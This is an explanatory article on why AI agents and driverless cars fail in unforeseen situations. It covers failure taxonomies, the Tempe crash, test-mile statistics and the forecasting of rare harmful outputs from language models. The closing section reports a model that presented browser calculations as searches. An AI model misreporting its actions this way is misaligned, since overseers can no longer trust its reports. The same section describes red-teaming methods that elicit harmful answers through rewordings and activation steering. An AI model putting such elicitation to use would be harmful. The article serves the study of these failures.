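# Why agents fail in unforeseen situations: rare cases, costly hardware, software bugs and missing abilities

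## The sources of failure and how to tell them apart

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Warehouse robots, driverless cars, and language models that can search the web, edit files and send email are all agents. Designers prepare each agent for some range of situations. Outside that range, it may have no acceptable action ready and may freeze, carry on as if nothing had changed, or do damage. Engineers usually attribute such failures to four sources: cases the designers thought too unlikely to handle, common cases that would have needed expensive hardware, software bugs, and gaps in the agent's reasoning, sensors or moving parts.

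These sources of failure are hard to tell apart from the outside because they can all produce the same behaviour. For example, a hotel robot carrying towels to a room might reach the lift and stay there for any of several reasons. It may have no arm to press the button, because an arm cost more than the maker wanted to spend. A fire alarm may have put the lift out of normal service, and nobody programmed a response to that. A bug may be calling the lift to the wrong floor. The laser scanner may not detect mirrored doors, so the robot keeps waiting after they open. Or the lift may be half full of people and luggage, and the program can't work out before the doors close whether the robot will fit.

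Savioke, an American company, ran into the trouble with buttons when it built its Relay robot for hotels. Each hotel had a lift from a different manufacturer, and the permits and inspections for an electronic link put many installations months behind schedule, according to The Robot Report's *Savioke Relay+ Features New Mechanical Elevator Interface*. In December 2021 Savioke released a version with a camera-guided mechanical finger that presses the lift buttons, and set-up time fell from more than four months to as little as four hours. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon had a cheaper solution. Their robots have no arms and ask people nearby for help with handling objects, according to the university's *CoBot Mobile Service Robots*.

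The right repair depends on the source of the failure. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) describes two pavement delivery robots that ran into glass bus shelters in Chicago, two days apart, in March 2026. Serve Robotics, which ran one of them, said that three sensors had failed at the same time to detect glass that was barely visible in the robot's own video. Coco Robotics, which ran the other, blamed dull light and a remote human operator who chose to steer through the shelter. Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. Coco retrained its operators, which would probably have done little to prevent the crash of Serve's robot.

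### A model of failure and five questions

A little notation makes the differences exact. A situation, *s*, is the state of the world and the agent at a moment when the agent must act. The agent never has access to *s* itself, only to an observation, *h(s)*, which is whatever its sensors have delivered. A sensor can be a camera or a microphone or, for a software agent, a file, a web page or a tool's result.

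The set *A* contains the actions available to the agent, and its actuators determine what is in it. A robot's actuators are its wheels, brakes and arms. A software agent's actuators are the tool calls it has permission to make. *Acc(s)* is the set of acceptable actions in situation *s*, meaning those whose results meet a stated minimum standard, whether or not they are the best. The policy, *π*, is the rule, program or trained model that turns an observation into an action. The agent fails at *s* when

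*π(h(s)) ∉ Acc(s)*,

that is, when the action its policy picks is not among the acceptable ones.

Someone has to set a standard before the robot's behaviour can count as a failure. Waiting by the lift all night is a failure if the hotel requires the towels to arrive within twenty minutes, but it is acceptable if the hotel requires only that nobody trips over the robot.

You can find the source of a failure by imagining a policy that has every advantage, then removing the advantages one at a time until that policy fails too. This gives five questions, in a fixed order.

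1. *Is any available action acceptable?* Even a policy with complete knowledge of *s* has to choose from *A*. If *A* and *Acc(s)* have no member in common, no better software or camera would have helped. Either the agent lacks an actuator or the situation has no acceptable way out.
2. *Is one action acceptable in every situation that looks the same to the agent?* A real policy has only *h(s)*, so it must give the same answer in every situation *s′* for which *h(s′) = h(s)*. If no single action in *A* belongs to *Acc(s′)* for all of them, the agent will fail in at least one, however well it reasons. It lacks a sensor.
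3. *Could the agent work it out in time?* A suitable action exists, but the agent has to find it with its own processor and methods before the moment passes. If it cannot, it lacks reasoning.
4. *Did the designers provide for the case?* The agent had the means, but nobody gave it the rule, the instruction or the training examples. The designers left the case out.
5. *Does the code do what they intended?* If not, there is a bug.

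If the answer to every question is yes and the agent still failed, the response the designers intended was unacceptable, and the mistake is in the specification.

The order matters, because repairing one shortfall can expose the next. Suppose a robot delivering towels finds the lift doors shut. The lift may be slow or it may be in fire service, and the robot's camera image is the same in both cases. The robot should wait if the lift is slow, or the towels will never arrive, but in a fire it should leave so that the lobby is clear for firefighters. No single action suits both situations, so the robot lacks a sensor. Oitzman (2025), in *Otis shares the secrets to controlling elevators for robots*, reports that the lift manufacturer Otis now sends robots this information over a cloud connection, including notice that the lift has gone into fire service or that a medical team has taken it over.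 The robot can then tell the two situations apart, but it will still stand there if its maker hasn't written an emergency routine, which Otis encourages robot companies to do. In that case the failure lies in what the designers provided and no longer in what the robot can sense.

The sensing question is too strict if taken literally, because almost any observation is compatible with some bizarre situation in which the usual action would be a disaster. A workable version is whether some action is acceptable with high enough probability, given what the agent has observed. Actions that gather information also count. If the robot can wait one minute and then message the front desk, and that is acceptable whether the lift is slow or in fire service, it does not need the extra sensor.

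For trained models, the last two questions are hard to separate. Designers don't write code for each request a language model might receive. Their intentions are spread over training examples, written guidelines and a reward function, the formula that scores the model's outputs during training. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the difficulty in terms of contracts. A complete specification would have to define the right action and reward for every possible input and output, and real uses are too complex for anyone to list them all. So when a language model does something unacceptable in an unusual case, there is often no intended response to compare with its behaviour, and whether to call the result an omission or a bug is partly a matter of convention.

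### Why a gap exists and what is missing

The usual list of sources mixes reasons a gap exists (rarity, cost and mistakes) with things that are missing (reasoning, sensors and actuators). A hotel robot without an arm fits both categories, as a case of costly hardware and of a missing actuator, so anyone who adds up failures by source will count it twice. Classifying each failure separately by why the gap exists and by what is missing avoids this.

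| | Reasoning is missing | A sensor is missing | An actuator is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The case is rare** | Driverless cars halt for seagulls that will not move | A robot vacuum takes a sleeper's hair for dust | An office assistant program finds a leaked password but has no permission to cancel it |
| **Handling it costs too much** | A cheap processor cannot plan a path into a crowded lift before the doors close | A pavement robot has no ultrasonic sensor to detect clean glass | A hotel robot has no arm for lift buttons |
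| **Someone made a mistake** | A program sorts floor numbers as text, so that 10 comes before 9 | A faulty camera program repeats an old picture after the doors have opened | An update swaps the commands for opening and closing a door |

The seagull and vacuum examples are real incidents. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar) describes driverless cars in Boston that were programmed not to hit obstacles, so they stopped for birds standing in the road. The cars could have edged forward until the birds flew off, and their developers later added that knowledge. The vacuum caught the hair of a woman asleep on her floor in South Korea. This problem came up only after the product went on sale in Asia, where sleeping on the floor is not rare. "Rare" describes how often a case appears in the designers' own experience or data,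 which can differ greatly from how often customers encounter it.

The rows do not cover everything. For example, parts wear out, and a burned-out motor removes an action from *A* just as never fitting the motor would. The five questions still apply without change, because a situation includes the state of the agent as well as the world. The robot with the burned-out motor fails at the question about available actions, and the reason is wear.

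An investigator can often establish what is missing by examining the machine. Why it is missing depends on what people decided years earlier, and the evidence for that tends to be worse. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a control system called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down based on the reading of a single sensor, which measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. *AI Failures* (Banerjee and Chanda, 2020) considers it far-fetched, given Boeing's engineering heritage, that the company used one sensor merely to save money or time, and blames teams that worked in isolation from one another. But a company's heritage is weak evidence about a particular decision, and the paper also reports the view that Boeing rushed the system through development. The crashes therefore have a clear column in the table but not a clear row.

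Earlier lists of causes mostly mix up two questions: why a gap exists and where it is. Banerjee and Chanda's list, the closest to the one above, sorts failures into omissions in the design, wrongly triggered actions, misread input, hardware that does not work reliably across environments, and an inability to make moral judgments. Their example of an omission is a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas that stopped for a reversing lorry but did not sound its horn, so the lorry clipped it. "Omission" is a reason for a gap, while "hardware" is a place where one can be, and a single failure can easily be both. The category about moral judgment is also dated, because it assumes that systems attach one fixed meaning to each signal, which present-day language models do not do.

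In 1994 the computer scientist Peter Neumann published a table of computer risks, sorted largely by where problems enter, such as requirements, design, wiring and chips, program bugs, operation or maintenance. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, reproduce the table and call it too broad in some respects and too narrow in others. They leave hardware out of their own scheme because, they argue, it matters less and less as software moves freely between machines. A robot that cannot press a button is a counterexample, though the argument may hold for office software. Scott and Yampolskiy classify failures by their consequences, how preventable they were, the stage of development at which they entered, and human intention. On their scale of intention, a failure is accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it and negligent if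 somebody could have foreseen it but didn't. Neither description fits a case that the designers foresaw but left out to save money.

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) identified four groups of failure from 283 reported cases between 2012 and 2021: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures that appear after deployment, and false or inflated claims about what a product can do. The last group concerns sellers more than agents. Some of the impossible tasks are extreme cases of the sensing question. For example, software that tries to infer criminality from a photograph of a face fails because nothing in the picture bears on the answer, so a better program would fail too.

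*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) presents a database of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. It separates causes from effects more deliberately than the other schemes, classifying each risk once by its cause (whether a human or an AI brought it about, on purpose or not, before or after deployment) and again by the kind of harm. Its categories are coarse for the present subject, though, because most of the failures in the table above would fall into just one of its 24 subdomains, "lack of capability or robustness".

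### Design scope, malfunction and insufficiency

Wray, Jones and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, use the term "design scope" for the cases that designers provided for. They reason that an agent in the open world can meet infinitely many situations, but money and training time are finite, so designers have to make assumptions. For example, a team building a driverless car for North America might train it only to drive on the right. Together, these assumptions, stated or unstated, define the scope. An unforeseen situation is one outside the scope, for which nobody prepared a response.

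The word "unforeseen" applies more to the agent than to its designers. Savioke's engineers came to know all about lift buttons, but their knowledge did not make a robot without the mechanical finger any better prepared for them.

Wray and colleagues divide situations outside design scope into three categories. Many agents first turn raw observations into internal features, such as "lane edge" or "vehicle ahead", and then choose an action based on those features. The division relies on this first step, which the formula above includes in *π* but doesn't show separately.

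An *out-of-distribution* situation has familiar features in an unfamiliar combination or at unfamiliar values. For example, a car that has trained on roads with speed limits below 100 miles an hour may have to drive much faster. It has the right concepts but no policy that confidently applies. In a situation *out of designed-feature scope*, the sensors deliver the information the agent needs, but the agent has no feature to represent it. This happens when a camera-based lane-following system that has never encountered snow drives on a snowy road. The camera captures the snow, but nothing in the program represents it. A situation is *out of observation* when the sensors cannot detect what matters. For example, a vehicle near an active volcano that cannot distinguish lava from rock will plan its way around both in the same way.

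The lava case is a failure at the sensing question. Snow and high speed both get past that question and fail further down, at reasoning or at what the designers provided. The categories are conceptual, and Wray and colleagues do not count how often each occurs. Nor are they quite consistent about the first, since their introduction contrasts out-of-distribution situations with those outside design scope and their table then lists them as one kind of it. A larger gap is that missing actuators have no category at all, although the definition of design scope does mention the actions open to the agent. A robot that recognises a lift button perfectly and has nothing to press it with has no place in the scheme. Bugs have none either, and rightly, because a bug can strike in the middle of the design scope on an ordinary day. (The paper's main business is a set of eight requirements for how an agent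 should respond once it is outside its scope.)

Road-vehicle engineers distinguish bugs from other shortfalls in two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions, in which an electrical or electronic system departs from its intended behaviour because of a random hardware failure, such as a broken wire, or a systematic failure, such as a bug. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers hazards in a system that has no such fault. The car does what its makers built it to do, but that is not good enough, which the standard calls an insufficiency.

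ISO (2022) divides insufficiencies into those of specification and those of performance. A car has an insufficiency of specification if it cannot handle an uncommon road sign because nobody included the sign in the specification. A performance insufficiency is a limit on technical capability. ISO's examples are limited calculation, sensor range and actuation, which match reasoning, sensors and actuators almost exactly. Either kind can have no effect until a particular feature of a scene, called a "triggering condition", activates it. For example, an emergency braking system may work for years and then mistake a sign beside a motorway for the car in front.

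ISO acknowledges that an insufficiency could be called a kind of systematic fault, but it separates the two because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended behaviour is safe. Engineers look for bugs by comparing the code with the intended behaviour, so they cannot find flaws in that behaviour this way. The Chicago crash shows why the distinction matters. When Serve's chief executive said that three sensors "failed", he could have meant that they broke or that they worked but could not register clean glass. His account of the video suggests the second. If so, fitting three new sensors of the same kind would not have prevented the crash.

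ISO 21448 also uses a narrower concept than design scope, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which a driving system is designed to function. ISO notes that "designed" here means "specified", so the operational design domain is the part of the design scope that somebody wrote down. Unstated assumptions, such as that customers sleep in beds, are only in the design scope. The standard may still change, since ISO listed it for revision in October 2025.

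### When designers leave a case out

Rare cases and costly common cases look like separate problems, but one rule goes a long way towards explaining both. Designers tend to handle a case only if its frequency times its harm exceeds the cost of handling it. For a case *i*, they handle it if

*fᵢ × Hᵢ > Cᵢ*,

where *fᵢ* is the number of times the case will come up over the product's life, *Hᵢ* is the harm that a good response would prevent each time, and *Cᵢ* is what it costs to build and maintain that response. A case can fall short because *f* is tiny or because *C* is large.

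In an invented example, a company has 1,000 hotel robots that will each run for five years. A robot meets a lift in fire service once in ten years, so the fleet will have 500 such encounters. Each costs $40 in staff time, for a total of $20,000. If a tested response costs $30,000 to write, the company leaves it out. The same calculation applies to fitting an arm that can press lift buttons. A robot that rides the lift twenty times a day will make 36,500 trips in five years. If an employee has to press the button each time at a cost of 20 cents, the total is $7,300 per robot, so an arm is worth fitting at $5,000 but not at $10,000.

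If the fleet grows to 10,000 robots, the fire-service problem costs $200,000, while the software to deal with it still costs $30,000, so the company writes it. The calculation for the arm stays the same, apart from any bulk discount, because every robot needs its own. Growth therefore tends to close gaps that software can close, but not hardware gaps.

Economists explain the gaps in legal contracts in much the same way, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the comparison to AI. Designers, like people drafting a contract, may choose not to spend more effort on finding contingencies or coding for them. Parties to a contract also leave out some contingencies because nobody could observe or verify them, which is the legal version of the sensing problem. They leave out others on purpose because they expect to renegotiate once they know more. The equivalent for a robot is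 a software update after the first accident, such as Serve's change to its robots' speed near bus shelters.

The cost of handling a case, *C*, should include any harm to ordinary performance as well as the engineers' wages. Banerjee and Chanda point out that a driverless car that brakes for more possible threats gives a jerkier ride, while one that ignores most of them rides smoothly but will eventually hit somebody. A response to a one-in-a-million case may therefore make the other 999,999 slightly worse.

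The cases designers leave out are not necessarily the ones they should leave out. When designers estimate the harm a failure would cause, they are likely to count only the harm that comes back to them through lawsuits, refunds or bad publicity. A pedestrian who could be hit by the car would estimate the harm differently.

The rule also gives designers too much credit, because it assumes they have a list of cases to consider. Few contracts in force in 2020 stated what should happen in a pandemic. Such a clause would have taken a few lines to write, and its absence cost some of the parties a great deal, so comparing cost and harm does not obviously explain why it was missing. Much the same may be true of the robot vacuum. Its makers could have weighed the number of customers who sleep on the floor against the price of a better sensor, but only if someone had thought of that case.

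## Rare cases that designers leave out

Many failures happen because designers try to specify a program's every action in advance but overlook some operating conditions. The problem is worse with agents that choose their own actions, because it is impractical to check how they will respond to every condition they might meet.

### Why designers miss cases

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) gives five reasons why engineers cannot predict everything an autonomous system will encounter. People keep inventing things after a system goes on sale, so a delivery robot from 2010 may have no category for electric scooters. Successful products spread to places their developers don't know, as the robot vacuum did. Busy environments have far more combinations of circumstances than anyone can test. Attackers look for situations the developers did not prepare for. Developers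 also leave out some unlikely events to save time and money, often because they expect people nearby to help.

In that last situation, somebody imagined the case and dismissed it. A dismissed case is easier to put right than one nobody imagined, because whoever dismissed it had a reason, such as an estimate of how often it would happen. The company can check that estimate once its robots are in use, or recalculate it when the fleet grows. Designers have to search for the cases nobody imagined. Marron and colleagues suggest picturing the system somewhere harder than the place it is meant for. The designers of a car for quiet suburbs might imagine it in a narrow medieval alley full of tourists, then ask which of the resulting problems could also occur in a suburb. Designers can also study famous failures of similar systems or challenge colleagues to make the system fail.

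Designers are especially likely to dismiss a case wrongly when it needs two things to go wrong at once. Suppose a robotaxi loses its mobile connection for one hour in every 1,000 and meets dead traffic lights for one hour in every 1,000. If these faults were independent, they would coincide for one hour in a million, which a designer might reasonably ignore. But a power cut can cause both. If half of the traffic-light failures come from power cuts that also take down the phone network, the faults coincide for one hour in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, warns that a power outage could leave a large number of robotaxis needing help from remote staff at the same moment.

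### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles an hour. The software classified her first as a vehicle and then as an unknown object, and switched between the two several times before settling for a while on "bicycle". Every time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her past positions, so it could not tell that she was walking steadily across the road. It treated her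 as stationary or as travelling along the next lane.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, this was because she was not at a crosswalk and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second because Uber was concerned about false alarms. By then the car could not avoid her within the braking limits Uber had set. For such cases, Uber had designed it to sound a warning and slow down gradually instead of braking hard. The human operator had been looking down towards her phone. She took the wheel a fiftieth of a second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

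The car had adequate sensors and brakes, but its designers had not provided for this situation. Even within Uber's braking limits, it needed only about 40 metres to stop from that speed, and it was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB, however, named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever its own system was driving. In simulations that assumed perfect sensing, Volvo found that this braking would have avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements, and would have cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

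People cross roads away from crosswalks all the time, so it is odd to call this a rare case. Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, wrote in Robohub's *Almost every thing that went wrong in the Uber fatality* (2018) that even the most basic self-driving car should be able to handle someone crossing several lanes of open road. Uber's engineers had partly planned for such people. The software could predict a path across the middle of a block for someone it kept recognising as a pedestrian, but it could not handle a person with a bicycle, away from a crosswalk, whose label kept changing. Koopman gives a similar example of ordinary things that cause trouble in combination. A car at a stop sign should wait until a pedestrian leaning on the pole has crossed, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round.

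Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's label changes.

### The rule of three

A run of 50,000 trips sounds like strong evidence, but there is a simple way to work out how much it can establish. Suppose each trip has the same small chance, *p*, of a certain kind of accident, and that trips are independent. The chance of *n* trips in a row without one is

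*(1 − p)ⁿ*.

To find the highest accident rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

*n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p ≈ 3/n*.

By the rule of three, if an event does not occur in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*, because any higher rate would produce *n* trials without the event less than 5% of the time.

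The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving fleet, but no car hit a pedestrian in any of them. By the rule of three, 50,000 trips without such a crash are compatible with a rate as high as one in 16,700 trips. Even that figure understates the risk from the software alone, because human operators could take over when it went wrong.

Deaths are so rare per mile that measuring their rate takes many more miles of testing. Koopman (2023) uses a US figure of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, and notes that we should therefore expect none in a test campaign of ten million miles. We should also expect none from average human drivers over that distance, so a campaign without a death provides almost no evidence about whether the software is better than they are.

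### How many miles are enough?

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, asked whether test driving could show that driverless cars are safe. Americans drove nearly three trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

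Measuring the death rate takes far longer than putting an upper bound on it. The random error in a count of *k* deaths is roughly the square root of *k*, so an estimate to within 20% at 95% confidence needs about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, one contributor accepts the calculation but asks why the fleet should have only a hundred cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would take 14 years.

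Less serious crashes are common enough to measure much sooner. The website Driverless Future applied the same reasoning to crashes that cause an injury, which it put at 56 per 100 million miles, and found that 5.4 million miles without one would be enough. Including police-reported crashes without injuries lowers the figure to 1.5 million miles.

Waymo, the largest driverless fleet to publish such results, has now gone well past those distances. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. They had about three of these more serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Chance can't account for a gap that large, because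 three observed crashes are compatible with a true average of up to about nine, which would still be 85% below the human figure.

The total is close to the 275 million miles in the calculation for deaths, but that calculation assumed a record with no deaths and no changes to the cars or roads. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that every software update, and every change in the surroundings, may invalidate the earlier miles. Average American drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few for a precise comparison. Quartz (2026) gives a total of over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet was adding roughly 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it would need more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion.

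The results also apply only to conditions the cars have driven in. Quartz reports that they drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, and Waymo notes that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall. Even within those cities, a low average crash rate doesn't show how much of the remaining danger comes from hazards that no car in the fleet has encountered.

### The chance that the next hazard is new

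Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together as codebreakers in the Second World War, found a way to estimate the probability that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before. It is

*N₁/n*,

where *n* is the number of observations so far and *N₁* is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once. To see why this works, take any one observation out of the record and pretend it is the next one to arrive. It will be new if it was the only example of its kind, and it won't be if there was another. The share of observations that are the only one of their kind is therefore a good guess at the chance that the next will be new. If a robotaxi company has logged 200 strange events, and 60 of them were of kinds that happened only once, there is about a 30% chance that the next strange event will be of a new kind.

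The estimated chance of a new kind of event depends on how finely the engineers divide events into kinds. If every event gets its own label, the estimate is always 100%. A sensible rule is to treat two events as the same kind if the same repair would deal with both.

Rare hazards can cause frequent trouble when there are many kinds of them. Suppose a driverless car cannot handle 10,000 kinds of hazard, and each occurs once per 100 million miles. The car will meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average.

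After ten million miles of testing, the fleet has had about 1,000 encounters with hazards. Any one kind had an average of 0.1 encounters, so the chance that it has turned up at least once is

*1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095*.

The fleet has therefore met about 952 of the 10,000 kinds of hazard. If the engineers fixed all of these without breaking anything else, the total rate of unhandled hazards would fall by only 9.5%, from one every 10,000 miles to one every 11,050.

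The engineers could have used the Good–Turing estimate to predict how often new hazards would appear, even without knowing how many kinds exist. About 905 kinds turned up exactly once in 1,000 encounters, so the chance that the next hazard will be new is about 90.5%. They would need about 69 million miles to halve the original hazard rate and 230 million to cut it by 90%. They could hardly confirm their repairs on the road either, because by the rule of three they would have to drive 300 million miles without trouble from a particular hazard just to show that its rate was below the original one in 100 million.

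The result is very different if a few kinds of hazard are much more common than the rest. Suppose the car still meets a hazard every 10,000 miles, but ten kinds account for 90% of encounters and the other 9,990 share the remaining 10% equally. Each common kind appears about 90 times in ten million miles, so the engineers find all ten.

| After ten million miles | All kinds equally rare | Ten kinds dominate |
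|---|---|---|
| Encounters with hazards | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds met at least once | 952 | 110 |
| Kinds met exactly once | 905 | 99 |
| Chance that the next hazard is new | 90.5% | 9.9% |
| Fall in the total rate after fixing every kind met | 9.5% | 90.1% |
| Miles between unhandled hazards afterwards | 11,050 | 101,000 |

Fixing hazards one at a time works very well here at first. After the first half million miles, the engineers could have cut the rate by 89%. The next nine and a half million miles bring the total reduction to only 90.1%, because nearly all the remaining hazards are rare. A company that extrapolated from its early progress would greatly overestimate its later gains.

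Koopman has made this argument about real roads for years. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a "heavy tail" of surprises could defeat a strategy of driving until something fails, fixing it, and driving on. A heavy tail here means a huge number of rare events that are each very unlikely but together too dangerous to ignore. In his later essay, Koopman compares this to studying a lottery by looking at a million tickets. The sample would probably not include a grand prize, although the grand prize is the main reason people buy tickets. He thinks driverless cars are at least a decade away from handling enough rare cases by themselves, if they ever do.

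How far this is true depends partly on how much each repair covers. In the example, each repair removes one kind of hazard. If each also removed nine similar kinds, the hazards would in effect form 1,000 groups of ten. The fleet would meet 63% of these groups in ten million miles, so the total rate would fall by 63% instead of 9.5%. A trained model may well generalise like this, since a car that has learned to avoid one sort of debris probably does better with others. But repairs can also fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that such faults are harder to correct when a single trained model does everything from processing camera images to steering, though he says the cause is still unclear.

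Koopman defines an edge case, the industry's usual term for these situations, as anything under-represented in the training data. He concludes that any mistake a car makes without an equipment fault must be an edge case, which makes it hard to test whether the tail is heavy. The Tempe crash would count as an edge case, although Uber could have prevented it by changing how its software stored an object's history. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful because a company can calculate it from its own logs. If the share of kinds of situation seen only once stays high as the cars drive more miles, most of the danger is still in cases nobody has met. If it falls quickly, a few kinds probably dominate.

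### Making dangerous events common in simulation

Simulated miles are cheap, but an accurate simulation of ordinary traffic produces dangerous events as rarely as real traffic does. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, who study the safety of driverless cars, call this the "curse of rarity". It hampers training as well as testing. If one example in a million contains a dangerous event, a model learns very little from the other 999,999 about how to respond to it, and collecting more data in the same proportions improves the model very slowly.

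Testers can make dangerous events happen more often in the simulator and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the driverless car crashes in one of every 100 such cases. The crash rate is then one per million trips. An ordinary simulation would need 100 million trips to produce 100 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. If the simulator includes a dangerous cut-in on every trip, 10,000 trips will produce 100 crashes. The tester gives each crash a weight of 1/10,000, because dangerous cut-ins are that much rarer on real roads, and gets the same estimate from a ten-thousandth as many trips.

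The weight depends on an estimate of how often the event happens on real roads, though. If the tester assumes that dangerous cut-ins happen on one trip in 10,000 and they really happen on one in 2,000, the result will be five times too low, however many trips the tester runs. The method also only works if everything that can happen on the road has some chance of happening in the simulator. A simulator can make an event more frequent only if somebody has included it, or if it can arise from a combination of things they included. So this kind of testing is good for measuring rare cases that somebody has imagined, but much less useful for finding others.

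### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Language models have a similar problem of scale. Developers typically test them on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, and the public then sends them billions a day. The same query can also produce a different answer each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small safety-trained models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most probable reply. When the researchers sampled 10,000 of its replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

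*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use such small probabilities to predict what will happen at a larger scale. The researchers first measure each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has never produced a bad reply may still have a probability of one in a million, so the researchers have something to measure before anything goes wrong. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

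Let *Q(n)* be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large *n*,

*−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)*,

where *c* and *k* are constants. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then shrinks −ln *Q* by the same factor. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. The researchers estimate the constants by fitting a straight line, on suitable logarithmic scales, to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

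For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The values of −ln *Q* are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln *Q* by two-thirds. Two more tenfold increases would bring it down to 4.1, so the worst query in 100,000 would have a probability of about one in 60. A test of 1,000 queries with one reply each would very probably have found nothing wrong.

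To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and compared forecasts from small samples with the results from much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the probabilities instead of just the highest, were too low 72% of the time. The forecasts are useful for deciding which risks to investigate, but with an error of up to a factor of ten, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%.

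There are two larger weaknesses. Most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute, but a model can give the same information in many different words. The forecasts also assume that the public's queries resemble the test queries.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to deal with the problem of fixed sentences. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability of one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026)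 presents RARETRAP, a method for models that don't allow such access. It estimates how often ordinary prompts will cause extreme use of computing resources, and was tested on ten open-weight models and two frontier ones.

It is harder to tell whether test queries resemble real ones, because small differences in wording can greatly change a model's answers. Angell and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-4 on a question about spreading xenophobia and on 25 rewordings of it written by another model. The worst rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. None of the rewordings was meant to get round Phi-4's safeguards.

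Designers can take realistic queries from real users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes using a new model to replay past conversations and checking its replies for unwanted behaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations. Its predicted rates of unwanted behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, although the worst errors were about ten times larger. The replays would also have revealed before release that one model was using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, a behaviour nobody had thought to test for.

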